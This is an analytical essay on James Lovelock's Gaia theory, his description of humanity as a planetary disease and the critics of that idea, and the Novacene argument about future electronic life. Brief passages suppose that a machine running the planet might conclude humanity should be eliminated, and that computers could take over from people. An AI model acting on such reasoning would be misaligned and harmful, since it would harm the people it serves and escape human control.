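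Lovelock suspected that the Earth was near such a limit. He thought living things had offset the brightening Sun by removing carbon dioxide from the air but could not remove much more. The gas fell to about 180 parts per million (ppm) in the last ice age, and most plants grow poorly below that. People were now adding greenhouse gases and felling forests that helped to cool the tropics, which could cause a sudden jump to "a new and much-warmer steady state". He also used this argument against critics who called Gaia an excuse for industry to pollute, writing that a self-regulating system tolerates disturbance only while it is healthy. He did not call people a disease in 1986. He saw them as a part of the system that disturbed it but could also respond.

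Two years later he was harsher in *I Speak for the Earth* (1988), an article in Resurgence, where he wrote that if the Earth is a living organism, its species are expendable. If humans harmed the environment, they would in time disappear with "no more pity" than a nuclear missile's guidance computer shows its target. *The Ages of Gaia*, his second book on the theory, published the same year, uses the same image. He was describing a form of natural selection, in which organisms that spoil their surroundings leave fewer descendants, rather than a punishment. He put it more briefly in an interview, Moore's *James Lovelock* (2005), saying that any species that damages the environment for its progeny is doomed and that "Gaia gets rid of the mistakes".

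The words "for its progeny", missing in 1988, greatly change the claim, because natural selection removes species that harm their own descendants, not species that harm only others. The microbes that first filled the air with oxygen ruined it for most of the life around them, but their descendants are still among the most common organisms in the sea. Lovelock also did not say how soon a species that harms its own descendants would be removed.

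In 1988 he gave Resurgence readers milder advice, telling them to use cars, cattle and chainsaws in moderation. He and his family had planted about 20,000 trees. He described himself as the shop steward, or union representative, of the bacteria and all other life except humans, because humans had plenty of people to speak for them.

### A plague of people

In *Gaia: The Practical Science of Planetary Medicine* (1991), Lovelock likened people to a pathogen, or to the cells of a tumour, and gave the illness a mock-medical name, "disseminated primatemaia", meaning a plague of people. He wrote that there were now enough people to make humanity "a serious planetary malady".

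The two comparisons differ in that a pathogen enters the body from outside, whereas a tumour grows from the body's own cells. Highfield (1991), in *Chilling news from a world of daisies*, a newspaper interview about the book, used the tumour, saying that people had turned from a component of Gaia into a threat, just as a cell rebels and becomes a cancer. The tumour fits the theory better because humans evolved on the Earth like everything else. But the body can sometimes coexist with an infection, which it cannot do with a tumour, so Lovelock needed the infection comparison if he was to leave people any hope.

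Lovelock listed the Earth's other ailments in *A State-of-the-Earth View*, a January 1992 interview with The Christian Science Monitor: greenhouse fevers, acid-rain indigestion and ozone spots. The newspaper reported an excess of people as a key cause. Lovelock ranked the clearing of tropical forests for farming far above every other danger and put climate change second. He said the forests would all be gone by 2010 at the current rate. They shrank a great deal, but large areas are still standing. He was relaxed about ozone because the cure was known and amounted to a little dieting.

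He had also begun to look for signs of health that a planetary physician might observe. He told Highfield that he had put 50 colours of daisy in his Daisyworld model and then turned up its sun slightly. The stress briefly increased diversity, as rare colours began to spread. On a planet already in a bad state, the same small stress made things worse. "You almost get diversity as a sign of health," he said. He thought the band of rich tropical life on the real Earth might be a similar response to the warming after the last ice age, though he acknowledged that the model could be a caricature.

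### Four ways for an infection to end

In his foreword to Lovelock's *The Revenge of Gaia* (2006), the diplomat Crispin Tickell quoted the central passage of the diagnosis, in which Lovelock wrote that people had become so numerous that "our presence is perceptibly disabling the planet like a disease". Lovelock added that infections in humans can end in four ways: the invading organisms die, the infection becomes chronic, the host dies, or invader and host form a symbiosis that benefits both. He did not explain in that passage what each outcome would mean for people, but his other writings suggest most of the answers.

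If the invaders die, humanity disappears or nearly does, and the rest of life recovers. Lovelock described this elimination in 1988 and returned to the idea in 2021 when writing about Covid-19.

In a chronic infection, people would survive in numbers that kept the planet unwell, and they would then have to regulate it themselves. Lovelock dreaded this prospect, which he had called "permanent enslavement on the prison hulk of the spaceship Earth" in his 1979 book. In 2006 he compared it to kidney failure, in which the patient must adjust water, salt and protein every day, and dialysis helps but does not replace a healthy kidney.

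People would die too if their host, the Earth, died, but Lovelock did not expect humans to kill it. He told The Christian Science Monitor that conditions might flip to another state, after which life and Gaia would go on, perhaps without humans.

Lovelock wanted symbiosis between people and the planet. In *The Revenge of Gaia*, Tickell expressed this wish most fully, writing that the question was how to achieve it, but Lovelock's own articles suggest that he shared it. Biology has a good precedent in mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food. Margulis had persuaded other biologists that mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived independently. People could offer the planet the foresight that Lovelock had described in 1979 and, in return, keep a climate that suited them.

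The precedent is less encouraging given how infections become milder. A microbe that kills its host quickly may die with it, while gentler strains survive to infect others. This selection requires many hosts, but humanity has only the Earth, so people would have to become good partners to it by choice.

### Gray and Hern

The 1991 passage reached a wide audience through John Gray, then professor of European thought at the London School of Economics. His *Straw Dogs* (2002), which Macmillan's *Straw Dogs* page describes as a British bestseller, attacks the belief that humans, unlike other animals, can direct their own future. New Humanist's *The life of slime mold*, a hostile review, reports that Gray quoted the "planetary malady" sentence with approval. He called the human being a "plague animal" whose technology only hastens its self-destruction, and dismissed the Green hope of managing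 the planet better as another humanist delusion. According to Self, in *John Gray*, Lovelock was among those who praised the book before publication.

Gray had accepted Lovelock's diagnosis but dropped most of the hope, since people cannot choose symbiosis if they cannot choose their future. He did not hold this view for long. In *The Revenge of Gaia by James Lovelock*, his review of Lovelock's next book for The Independent, he agreed that human numbers were the root of the problem, but he also asked whether humanity could use science and technology to retreat in good order. That question makes sense only if people have some control over their future.

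Warren Hern, a physician and anthropologist in Colorado, arrived at a similar diagnosis. In a 1993 article quoted in the Washington Examiner, he wrote that the human species "now displays all four major characteristics of a malignant process". These are rapid uncontrolled growth, invasion of neighbouring tissue, spread to distant places, and loss of the specialised forms of healthy cells. He saw all four in the growth of cities. CU Boulder's *Doctor’s diagnosis for the Earth* (2022) reports that he regards this as a literal diagnosis. Hern is more careful in his own *Is Humanity a Cancer on the Planet?* (2023), where he calls the diagnosis a hypothesis that the evidence could refute, because people, unlike tumour cells, can think and decide to stop.

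One of Hern's comparisons is exact enough to check. In *How many times has the human population doubled?*, Hern (1999) noted that a tumour kills its host after 37 to 40 doublings and calculated that, at the growth rates of the time, the human population would reach that point in 200 to 400 years. Starting from one person, it takes about 33 doublings to reach 8 billion, and 37 would give 137 billion. Growth has since slowed, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at a little over 10 billion later this century, so this forecast will almost certainly fail. Hern answers that the growth of a cancer also slows shortly before the patient dies. But if slowing growth also supports the diagnosis, population figures can hardly count against it. He also counted doublings of energy use, which he expected to pass 37 early in this century, but it is unclear why a threshold for cell doublings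 should apply to energy.

### The fever

By 2005 Lovelock thought the illness was probably beyond treatment. He told Moore that some eminent climatologists believed "we've probably blown it already", and that he agreed. He wanted a "sustainable retreat" instead of sustainable development, meaning an orderly withdrawal from what people were doing to the planet.

Lovelock expected the worst for two reasons. The first was an event about 55 million years ago, at the start of the Eocene, when an eruption under the North Atlantic released roughly as much carbon as people have burned, which he estimated at a thousand billion tons. The temperature rose by 8 °C and took 200,000 years to return to normal. The second was a simple computer model. As he added carbon dioxide, the temperature at first stayed nearly constant, then began to wobble, and suddenly jumped to a new stable level when the ocean's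 algae died. He explained that where surface water is warmer than about 12 °C, it forms a layer that keeps nutrients from rising, and the algae starve. Warming spreads this layer across the sea until no algae remain to help cool the planet.

How worrying this is depends on how strongly algae cool the Earth. If Lovelock's forecast relied on algae seeding clouds, it has the weakness that Quinn and Bates found in that idea in 2011.

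Lovelock (2006) made the public announcement in *The Earth is about to catch a morbid fever*, published in *The Independent* on 16 January 2006. The article began with a young doctor who has to tell a patient that the biopsy shows a spreading tumour. Lovelock wrote that Gaia had made him a planetary physician and that he now had bad news too. The climate research centres, which he compared to a pathology laboratory, had reported that the Earth would soon pass into a fever that might last 100,000 years. He predicted that by the end of the century temperate regions would be 8 °C warmer and the tropics 5 °C warmer. Much of the tropics would turn to scrub and desert, billions of people would die, and the "few breeding pairs" left would live in the Arctic.

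He added that people had been unlucky to begin polluting "at a time when the sun is too hot for comfort". This repeats the 1986 argument, in which the Earth is an ageing patient whose ability to recover has declined. He also feared that industrial smoke was hiding part of the warming by reflecting sunlight, and that the smoke could clear within days if industry stopped.

In an interview published the same day (McCarthy, 2006, *Why Gaia is wreaking revenge on our abuse of the environment*), Lovelock explained why he expected a jump rather than a gradual rise. He said the living system was now amplifying changes instead of opposing them, and the amplification would grow as the system neared a threshold. He compared humanity to the passengers of a pleasure boat above Niagara Falls. They are safe while the engines run, but if the engines fail, the current carries them faster and faster towards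 the edge.

Lovelock forecast greater warming in *The Vanishing Face of Gaia* (2009). According to the zoologist Tim Flannery's review in The New York Review of Books, the book predicted that once carbon dioxide reached between 400 and 500 ppm, the Earth's average temperature would jump by 9 °C, from 15 to 24, within years or decades, and civilisation would collapse. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had projected a likely rise of 2 to 3 °C over the century. Lovelock's 2006 figures were already far above that, at nearly 7 °C for the whole planet if the polar regions warm as much as the temperate ones.

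Flannery agreed that the climate can jump, as it did at the end of the last ice age, but doubted that anyone could predict when or how far. Lovelock's model also produced a few cooler years just before the jump, so a run of cold summers would not be reassuring. Flannery saw that this makes the forecast nearly useless as a guide, because ordinary variation in the weather would look the same. In 2009 the air held about 390 ppm of carbon dioxide. It passed 400 ppm in the mid-2010s with no such jump, and Lovelock withdrew much of his alarm.

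In the book, Lovelock also proposed a new name for the disease, "polyanthroponemia", by analogy with polycythaemia, an excess of red blood cells. He defined it as a condition in which humans "overpopulate until they do more harm than good" (p. 151, quoted in Residua's *Polyanthroponemia*, 2009). According to Residua, the infection began when people first used fire and tools, and its incubation ended with the Industrial Revolution.

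The new name was in one way less harsh than the old one, because the body needs red blood cells to live and only an excess of them does harm. This is close to Lovelock's earlier view of people as partners in Gaia. Few readers noticed, partly because he mixed his terms. Britt, in *Die, Humans! Is Mother Nature Sick of Us?*, reported that the book called humanity "Earth's infection" and concluded, "We are the viruses."

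Lovelock's estimate of a healthy human population also shrank over the years. *The deification of Earth* (Lyons, 2009) quotes his 1979 guess that the Earth could regulate itself with anything below 10 billion people, if each used as much energy as people did then. In 2005 he told Moore that our standard of living would be possible for everyone if there were a billion people or fewer. Some of the difference is due to energy use, since the average person in 1979 used far less than the average Briton. The rest is because he grew less confident that the planet could absorb so much disturbance.

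### What counts as health in a planet

A doctor knows that 40 °C is a fever because other people have a temperature of about 37 °C. A planetary physician has only one patient, the Earth, and its temperature has varied a great deal. By Lovelock's own account, the Earth spent 200,000 years of the Eocene 8 degrees hotter than before, and it is not obvious whether it was ill then or healthy in a different state.

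In medicine the standard of health comes partly from function. Hearts exist today because they pumped blood for our ancestors, so a heart that pumps badly is diseased. Lovelock could not apply this standard to the Earth, which has no ancestors. He could not appeal to a purpose either, since he had insisted in 1986 that Gaia's regulation needs "neither foresight nor planning". His model had no correct temperature built in. "The Daisyworld thermostat has no set point," he wrote in 1989. By 2003 his theory was that the Earth regulates itself at a state habitable for "whatever is the current biota" (Lovelock 2003), meaning whichever organisms are alive at the time, so the healthy state changes when the organisms do.

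Lovelock's 1986 definition of health does not require a system to have a purpose, because it measures only how well the system resists disturbance and how fast it recovers. But a bad state can also be stable. Daisyworld stays hot and bare after its last daisies die, even if its sun dims a little, so it counts as very healthy by the test of resisting disturbance. Lovelock expected his overheated Earth to be stable too, so he needed a reason other than stability to call that state a fever and another stable state healthy.

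The microbes that first released oxygen make the problem worse, because they changed the chemistry of the air, the sea and the rocks more than people have. If a disease is a part of the living system that multiplies and disables the rest, those microbes were a disease. Yet Lovelock called the oxygen-rich planet they made healthy. An observer at the time could not have distinguished the illness from what he had once called growing pains.

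The palaeontologist Peter Ward, whose book The New York Review of Books discussed alongside Lovelock's, argued that life has repeatedly damaged its own surroundings, and that methane-producing microbes almost ended life 3.7 billion years ago by cooling the planet. He named this the Medea hypothesis, after the mother in Greek myth who killed her children. Lovelock had already answered the general point. He said that citing mass extinctions against Gaia was like saying that someone who catches flu is not alive. The planet recovers even when 90 per cent of species die, and he took the recovery as proof of health. This is a fair defence of Gaia, but it weakens his claim that humanity is a disease of the planet. If the Earth can lose that many species and count as healthy afterwards, humanity is a minor ailment for the planet, and the serious danger is to the species living now.

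Tickell wrote in his foreword that people were damaging Gaia's "present configuration" more than Gaia herself. The metaphor seems most defensible when read this way. Measured against the climate and species of roughly the last ten thousand years, the Earth's condition is worsening, and people are the cause. That standard comes from us, since we prefer the configuration we evolved in and depend on.

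The later field of planetary health mostly accepts this. *Grand (meta) challenges in planetary health* (2024) includes Lovelock's 1991 book among the field's early texts. A *Lancet* editorial defined the field's subject as the health of human civilisation and the condition of the natural systems that support it. *Planetary health and emancipatory worlding* (2025) criticises this definition for putting people at the centre, but the definition does at least make clear who the patient is. Lovelock's version also survives in *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* (2025), which describes a "patient Earth" in critical condition.

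### One disease, eight billion people

People differ widely in how much carbon dioxide they emit, whereas the bacteria in an infection all do much the same thing. *Nursing and Planetary Health* (2026) reports that the richest 1 per cent of people emit more than twice as much carbon dioxide as the poorest half of humanity, a difference of more than a hundredfold per person. The scholars Jason W. Moore and Donna Haraway have objected to the word "Anthropocene" because it blames humanity as a whole for what some people did, and the objection applies with more force to calling humanity a plague.

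Lovelock could have replied, correctly, that the atmosphere responds to total emissions regardless of who is responsible for them. He did not ignore consumption either, since in 2009 he described the trouble as "7 billion people aiming for first-world comforts". But the diagnosis affects the treatment. If the disease is the number of people, the cure is fewer of them, and many of the births to prevent would be in countries that emit very little. Treating the burning of coal and oil as the disease would instead mean changing the source of energy, mainly for the rich. Lovelock usually wrote as if the disease were the number of people, but the remedy he recommended most often was nuclear power, which replaces coal and oil.

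### The charge of misanthropy

Calling people a plague made Lovelock seem to dislike them, and he sometimes encouraged that impression. He told Moore that the Chernobyl disaster had been "the greatest gift ever" to the local wildlife because it drove the people out. In 2009 Lyons, a columnist for the online magazine *Spiked*, argued that Gaia was "an anti-human concept" because it implied that human life was worth no more than any other. Lyons thought it made sense to protect the environment when damage to it threatened human welfare, but not to treat the Earth as having interests of its own and put them above those of people. He connected this with Lovelock's politics. The book suggested that an orderly survival might require suspending democracy, as in wartime.

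Lovelock answered that he spoke as a physician. In the 2006 article he pointed out that doctors do not enjoy bringing bad news. "I'm usually a cheerful sod, so I'm not happy about writing doom books," he told McCarthy, and he called *The Revenge of Gaia* a wake-up call. The title was less vindictive than it sounded. He told Aldersey-Williams (2006), in *Outlook bleak for scum of the Earth*, that Gaia had "never been more than a metaphor", like a sailor's habit of calling a ship "she".

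Lovelock wanted each country to secure its food and energy so that civilisation could make what he called a powered descent. He also proposed a book of essential knowledge for every home, so that survivors of a collapse would not have to rediscover that bacteria cause disease. In 1988 he had told readers to stay selfish and keep the world fit for their grandchildren. He ended the morbid fever article by calling human civilisation a precious resource for the planet. He wrote that "we are not merely a disease", because people are also the Earth's nervous system, and through them Gaia has seen herself from space. He said that we "should be the heart and mind of the Earth, not its malady."

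This is enough to clear Lovelock of wanting people gone, but the medical comparison is still not a good way of saying what he meant. A physician's duty is to the patient, which here is the Earth. In the 2006 article, he describes his readers in turn as the patient's family, its disease and its nervous system. Doctors console a family and protect a nervous system, but they try to kill a disease. Anyone who took the diagnosis literally, including a machine in charge of the planet, could conclude that humanity should be eliminated, though Lovelock never did.

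The accusation has more substance when it concerns particular people. In *The Vanishing Face of Gaia*, Lovelock compared Britain, which he expected to stay habitable, to a ship taking on refugees, whose captain and officers must decide how many can board. He wrote that a lottery seemed fair but went against common sense, and that the sick, the lame and the old would have to stay behind. Flannery thought that few younger people would accept such fatalism. Many of the refugees would come from hot countries that had burned little fuel, but describing humanity as a plague does not distinguish them from the people already in Britain.

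## Lovelock's change of mind about human technology, 2010 to 2016

In April 2012 Lovelock, then 92, took back much of what he had predicted about the climate. "The problem is we don't know what the climate is doing," he told msnbc.com in a telephone interview (Johnston, *Climate Change Alarmist Takes a More Humble Approach*, 2012). He called his own recent books alarmist, along with Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth* and a book by Tim Flannery, who had doubted Lovelock's forecasts in 2009.

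Lovelock withdrew his predictions about the speed and scale of the disaster, including billions of deaths by 2100 and the last survivors living in the Arctic, saying he had been "extrapolating too far". He thought the warming had only been "deferred a bit". He still held that carbon dioxide from human activity was warming the planet, and that people should burn less fossil fuel and adapt.

His main evidence was that temperatures had stayed almost constant since 2000, and he thought twelve years "a reasonable time" to judge by. Twelve years was too short. Payne (2012) replied the next day in *Climate change* that natural variation can hide the trend for a decade or more, though every period longer than 22 years since 1945 showed warming. Over 90 per cent of the extra heat goes into the oceans, which had kept warming. Then 2014, 2015 and 2016 each became the warmest year on record.

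Lovelock gave a better reason in a 2014 interview, Scientific American's *"Gaia Hypothesis" Originator James Lovelock Reflects on His Career*. In ice cores, temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together so closely that he had been tempted to predict future temperatures directly from that relationship. He had forgotten that the ocean stores about a thousand times as much heat as the air and land surface, and so warms slowly. That is a reason to expect the warming later, but not to expect less of it in the end. The science writer Matt Ridley, who had long thought the danger exaggerated, was still delighted, and welcomed him to the "Lukewarmer Society" in *James Lovelock recants his alarmism*.

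The retraction allowed a more hopeful view of people. According to *In the media* on his website, Lovelock had told *The Guardian* in March 2010 that humans had not yet evolved to be "clever enough" to handle climate change. By 2012 he was planning a book on how people might help to regulate the Earth, as plants do.

### Newcomen's engine and the speed of invention

Lovelock's *A Rough Ride to the Future* (2014) begins its argument with Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, which burned coal to pump water out of mines. Drier mines yielded more coal, which fed more engines. Reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains that Lovelock treated this as an event in the planet's chemistry. The Earth had buried carbon and filled its air with oxygen, and people became "the catalyst" of the reaction between the two. Lovelock did not blame them, because they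 could not have known at the time.

Lovelock also thought the engine had begun a new kind of evolution. The Earthbound Report's *A rough ride to the future, by James Lovelock* (2014) quotes his claim that it soon ran "one million times faster than Darwinian evolution". His example was Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. He told Newsweek in 2015 that this had gone on for half a century. Fifty years at that rate is 25 doublings, an increase of more than 33 million times.

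The figure of a million is hard to check and is best taken to mean "very much faster". It would be right if the feature of an organism that matches computing power took two million years to double, but nobody can say which feature that is, and bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic within days. Monbiot (2014), in *Brilliance and Bunkum*, complained that the book gives no references and found serious errors in it. Lovelock blamed a ban on the insecticide DDT for a rise in malaria deaths to 2 million a year (pp. 126–127), although the American ban of 1972 still let manufacturers export DDT for malaria control. He also blamed renewable energy for British heating bills three to ten times as high as American ones (p. 135). When Monbiot asked for evidence, Lovelock offered the bills for a house in Devon and a comparable one in the United States.

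### Invention compared with natural selection

Technology has a rough equivalent for each of the things that natural selection depends on:

| | Organisms | Inventions |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the inheritance | Genes | Drawings, software and the skills of the people who build them |
| What makes the copies | The organism itself | Engineers, factories and imitators |
| Where variation comes from | Accidental mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Accidents, guesses and deliberate redesign |
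| What decides which variants spread | Survival and number of offspring | Buyers, investors, engineers and governments |

Poole (2014), in *The Gaia guy*, describes Lovelock's process as "human selection". People copy machines such as the steam engine and do most of the selecting, which makes the process more like dog breeding than the evolution of wolves.

Invention differs from natural selection most clearly in how variations arise. Mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs. James Watt, by contrast, noticed in the 1760s that Newcomen's engine wasted heat by cooling and reheating its cylinder at every stroke, so he added a separate chamber to condense the steam. An engineer can also reject a design before building it, or accept a worse version for a while on the way to a better one. This foresight, which natural selection lacks, is much of the reason invention is faster.

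Lovelock also blurred the difference in the other direction. Friends of Darwin's *Book review* objects to his suggestion that new species naturally appear in response to need (p. 61), calling it the language of Lamarck, the French naturalist who proposed a theory of evolution before Darwin. The objection is fair. Inventions often appear in response to need, and Lovelock seems to have attributed this feature of engineering to biology.

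Designers cannot foresee every effect of their inventions, however. Newcomen's customers wanted to drain their mines and did not intend to warm the planet. Over centuries, technology can have effects as unplanned as those of natural selection. But people can discover a harm and respond to it, as they did with CFCs. Schroeder (2015), in *Bleak Visions, Blind Spots*, pointed out that Lovelock described technology as evolving but treated human behaviour and institutions as fixed. This is hard to defend if people select technologies, because a tax or a law changes which inventions spread. Lovelock's pessimism about politics therefore needs support other than the speed of invention.

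### Humans as the planet's intelligence

Lovelock now wrote about people much more kindly. Resurgence's *The Prophet of Gaia* quotes his view that the living system has "through us, become sentient", and that our survival matters because human intelligence "is a property of the Earth". He had said something similar in 1979, but he now put more weight on information. Plants harvest sunlight, and Lovelock told Newsweek that people are "the first species to harvest information". He thought people might be as important to Gaia as the first photosynthetic organisms.

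This comparison eases a difficulty in Lovelock's earlier diagnosis of humanity as a disease, which would also have applied to the microbes that first released oxygen. Like those microbes, humans might be doing damage at the start of something valuable. But the microbes seem beneficial only because of what evolved afterwards, and nobody knows yet what will follow from computers.

Lovelock took from engineering his account of how technology might help the planet regulate itself. In a passage that African Business' *Gaia rights* (2014) quotes, he wrote that stabilising feedbacks "work best when powerfully amplified" and that fast-evolving technology could do the amplifying. The arithmetic of a simple thermostat shows what he meant. Suppose that for every degree of error that remains, the regulator supplies G degrees of correction. A disturbance of D degrees then leaves an error of

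D/(1 + G)

If G is 1, a disturbance of 4 degrees leaves an error of 2 degrees, and if G is 9, it leaves 0.4 degrees. But the amplifier has to push against the disturbance, and coal engines have pushed the wrong way for three centuries. A strong correction that arrives late can also make the system swing back and forth, which is a danger because the ocean responds slowly.

He did not want to apply the idea through geoengineering. In 2007 he and Chris Rapley, the head of the Science Museum, had proposed using vertical pipes to bring nutrient-rich water to the ocean's surface, where it would feed algae and "help the planet heal itself". But by 2014 he thought people could be no surer of geoengineering or renewable energy than eighteenth-century doctors were of mercury and bloodletting.

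Lovelock recommended retreating into dense, air-conditioned cities that ran on nuclear power and leaving the rest of the Earth to Gaia. Newsweek reports that he had predicted denser cities in a 1966 paper for Shell and told the company it could make money from "the avoidance of ecological disaster". His model was Singapore, which he described as thriving at 12.5 °C above the global average, according to Popular Science Books' *A Rough Ride to the Future* (2014). Singapore is a poor model for the whole world because it imports most of its food from land that can't be air-conditioned, and because it would get hotter too.

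Schroeder objected on moral grounds that only a few million people with advanced technology would live in these cities, under a temporary dictatorship, while many who had done little to cause the warming suffered outside. Lovelock also still wanted fewer people. He told Newsweek that he looked "with a great deal of equanimity" on a fall in population to about a billion, provided it was not too rapid.

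### Merging with machines

The book also has a chapter on electronic life. According to The Earthbound Report, it imagines an ecosystem in which silicon leaves turn sunlight into electricity, and electronic herbivores feed on the stored power and recycle the plants. Later forms built from graphene or diamond might withstand still more heat. African Business quotes Lovelock's suggestion that such beings might "take over from us the task of sustaining a self-regulating planet", which they would keep habitable for themselves.

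At this stage, Lovelock saw heat tolerance as the main advantage of electronic life. He told Newsweek that carbon-based life could not last beyond another 100 million years, but that a more heat-resistant kind might last another 500 million or even a billion. The Earthbound Report took the book to mean that a hotter world would suit electronic life better, so that people could "relax" about climate change. That is close to the opposite of his prediction in *Novacene*, where electronic life wants the planet kept cool. The suggestion that people could relax also confuses two problems on very different timescales, because beings that might outlast us under a brighter Sun are no help with this century's carbon dioxide. African Business doubted that they would appear in time.

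Lovelock was undecided about what would happen to people. In a passage Ridley quotes, he wrote that humans and computers together might give Gaia the wisdom for its next step "with or without us as the lead species". He told Newsweek that computers could conceivably destroy us and inherit the Earth, but he thought this unlikely because they were purely rational, whereas true intelligence was intuitive. He also expected machines to improve a million times faster than organisms, so this argument offers little reassurance.

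Lovelock preferred the idea of a merger, modelled on endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another to the benefit of both. Mitochondria began this way, as Margulis had argued, and so did the chloroplasts that carry out photosynthesis in plants. "I am already endosymbiotic," Lovelock told Newsweek, referring to his pacemaker, though he worried about hackers. He wrongly wrote that the first muscle cells were endosymbionts. Godfrey-Smith noted that mitochondria are more than 500 million years older than muscle, and that plants and fungi also have mitochondria.

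Symbiosis was also the hopeful one of the four outcomes Lovelock had listed for an infection. In that comparison people were the invader and had to find a way to live with their host, the Earth, whereas in the merger people are the host to the machines. The merger might help bring about symbiosis with the Earth if people with better minds took better care of the planet, but it would not guarantee it, since people with computers in their heads could still burn coal.

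A pacemaker is also a weak example of endosymbiosis. A cell passes on its mitochondria when it divides, so both partners do well or badly together, whereas no child inherits a parent's pacemaker. Partners that reproduce separately can still evolve to cooperate. Godfrey-Smith's example is acacia trees, which grow hollows for the ants that defend them. This cooperation evolved because trees that housed ants left more offspring. Implants have not evolved in this way to benefit the people who carry them, so patients, doctors and regulators have to reject the bad ones. Lovelock wrote that our implants already communicate with "the technicians that control them", who have no counterpart in the cell. He later dropped the idea of a merger and, in an interview with Discover, described electronic beings as a separate kingdom of life.

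### An elderly biosphere

In 2016 Lovelock wrote the introduction to *The Earth and I*, a collection of essays by scientists. *Leading environmentalist James Lovelock* (Johnston, 2016) quotes it at length. Lovelock called the Earth "an elderly biosphere" and said that an old biosphere, like an old animal, can die of an illness it would have survived when young, such as pneumonia. He again gave carbon-based life about 100 million more years. If life began 3.5 billion years ago, it has used up 97 per cent of its time, like someone of 78 who will die at 80.

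The Sun's extra heat alone cannot explain the limit. At 10 per cent per billion years, the Sun will brighten by 1 per cent in 100 million years, which adds only about 0.6 °C before any feedback. The estimate makes more sense alongside Lovelock's 1986 argument that living things have offset the brightening by removing carbon dioxide and have little left to remove.

His advice had changed more than his diagnosis. In 2006 he had cast himself as a doctor and the Earth as his patient, but now he thought it "hubris" to try to save the planet. He wrote that people's most important task might be to preserve themselves, especially their capacity for thought, wisdom and handling information. As far as anyone knew, no other species had been able to examine its history and imagine a different future.

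He added that some physicists suspect information is the fundamental basis of the cosmos, and that if they are right, human survival is crucial. This does not follow, because if everything consists of information, so do rocks and stars, and the theory gives no reason to value people more than either. The ability to think and understand is a better reason for wanting humanity to survive, but it would apply at least as well to a machine that could do both better and keep doing them on a hotter Earth.

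## The argument of Novacene, 2019 to 2021

In 2014 Lovelock hoped that people and computers would merge, and he thought electronic life would do well on a hotter Earth. Five years later, in *Novacene*, he had dropped both ideas. He now argued that electronic life would be separate from us but would need a cool planet as much as we do, and so would have a reason to leave us in peace.

The book came out on 4 July 2019, three weeks before Lovelock's hundredth birthday. In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future* (Powell, 2019), he said he had written it partly to support his family. "Money doesn't grow on trees!" he told Powell. His text ran to about 55,000 words and baffled his publisher. Appleyard, an old friend, spent three months shortening, clarifying and organizing it, and added some poetry. The ideas are clearly Lovelock's, since he repeated them in interviews,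 but the order and some of the phrasing may be Appleyard's.

The German edition, Lovelock and Appleyard's *Novozän*, has short chapters in three parts, and the part on the Novacene itself begins only at chapter 15. Lovelock gave no references. He distrusted step-by-step reasoning, which he thought could not explain a self-regulating system, and he never set out his argument that way.

### Seven premises

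The argument can still be reconstructed as seven premises. Most of the quotations below come from a long extract reprinted in *James Lovelock at 100* (Fisk, 2019). The page numbers come from Krzanowski's (2021) review, also called *Novacene*, and from *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*, an article for Earth Day.

| | Premise | Lovelock's words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Sun is brightening, and life keeps the Earth cool. | "It is life that has controlled the heat from the sun." |
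| 2 | Electronic life will grow out of present AI and surpass us. | "thousands then millions of times more intelligent than us" (p. 29) |
| 3 | It will be confined to the Earth and harmed by heat. | Above 50 °C, conditions would be "impossible for all life, including cyborgs". |
| 4 | It will need organic life for cooling. | "the available mechanism for achieving this is organic life" |
| 5 | It will see this and act on it. | "In their own interests, they will be obliged to join us" (p. 106) |
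| 6 | Keeping organic life includes keeping humans. | "eager to maintain our species as collaborators" |
| 7 | The succession is something to welcome. | "Do not be depressed by this. We have played our part." (p. 130) |

Lovelock had argued for the first premise since 1974. His evidence that life cools the Earth was better than his evidence that it adjusts the cooling as the Sun brightens. In *Novacene* he wrote that the Sun had brightened by 20 per cent over 3.5 billion years, whereas his lowest figure in 1974 was 30 per cent. According to *our cyborg progeny* in the London Review of Books, he thought even this increase should have heated the surface to 50 °C and sterilised the planet. By the fourth-root rule, 20 per cent more sunlight adds about 12 °C before any feedback. Reaching 50 °C would therefore require a high starting temperature or strong amplification by water vapour and carbon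 dioxide.

He also claimed that alien astronomers would judge the Earth too close to the Sun for life and choose Mars instead. Part of his evidence was that the Earth looks hotter than Venus from space, which he took as a sign that life pumps heat away. The Earth does give off more heat, about 240 watts per square metre against roughly 155 for Venus. But a planet at a steady temperature radiates as much energy as it absorbs, and Venus absorbs less because its bright clouds reflect about three quarters of the sunlight. The surface of Venus is hot because of its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere. Life may well have saved the Earth from a similar atmosphere, but the heat each planet gives off is not evidence of that.

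Lovelock had also become worried about the climate again. In 2014 he had thought people could manage the warming, but now he stressed that overheating was the greatest threat to life on Earth (p. 57).

### Why AlphaZero impressed him

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat a professional player of the board game go. Lovelock was impressed by how AlphaGo and its successor learned, though he granted that the win itself might not impress readers, since IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with learning, partly from human games and partly from playing against itself. AlphaZero, the successor announced in 2017, used no human games. It started with only the rules and became superhuman at chess, go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. At chess it examined 80,000 positions a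 second, while Stockfish, the best conventional program, examined 70 million, almost 900 times as many.

Lovelock concluded that AlphaZero had taught itself and had something like intuition. The intuition seems to have mattered more to him. He ranked intuition above logic in the book, and AlphaZero apparently removed an objection he had raised in 2015, when he told Newsweek that computers were unlikely to displace humans because they were purely rational.

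Lovelock was generous in saying that AlphaZero had achieved "autonomy". People chose the games, wrote the learning program and built the computers. Go also has exact rules and a definite winner, so the program could play millions of games and get a clear result from each. There is no comparable way to practise running a planet. Krzanowski objected that AlphaZero was not even close to human intelligence, and that computers had been beating people at selected tasks since the pocket calculator.

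Lovelock saw AlphaZero as part of a long development that began with the thermostat, to which he had granted a little intelligence in 1979, and continued through the mobile phone. He argued that computers already helped to make themselves, because no craftsman could build a phone's processor by hand. According to Bio Based Press, he defined the Novacene as the age in which computers design and construct themselves (p. 84). He thought electronic life could only have started with organic life as its parent and midwife, since nature does not supply parts such as fine, unbroken wires of pure metal.

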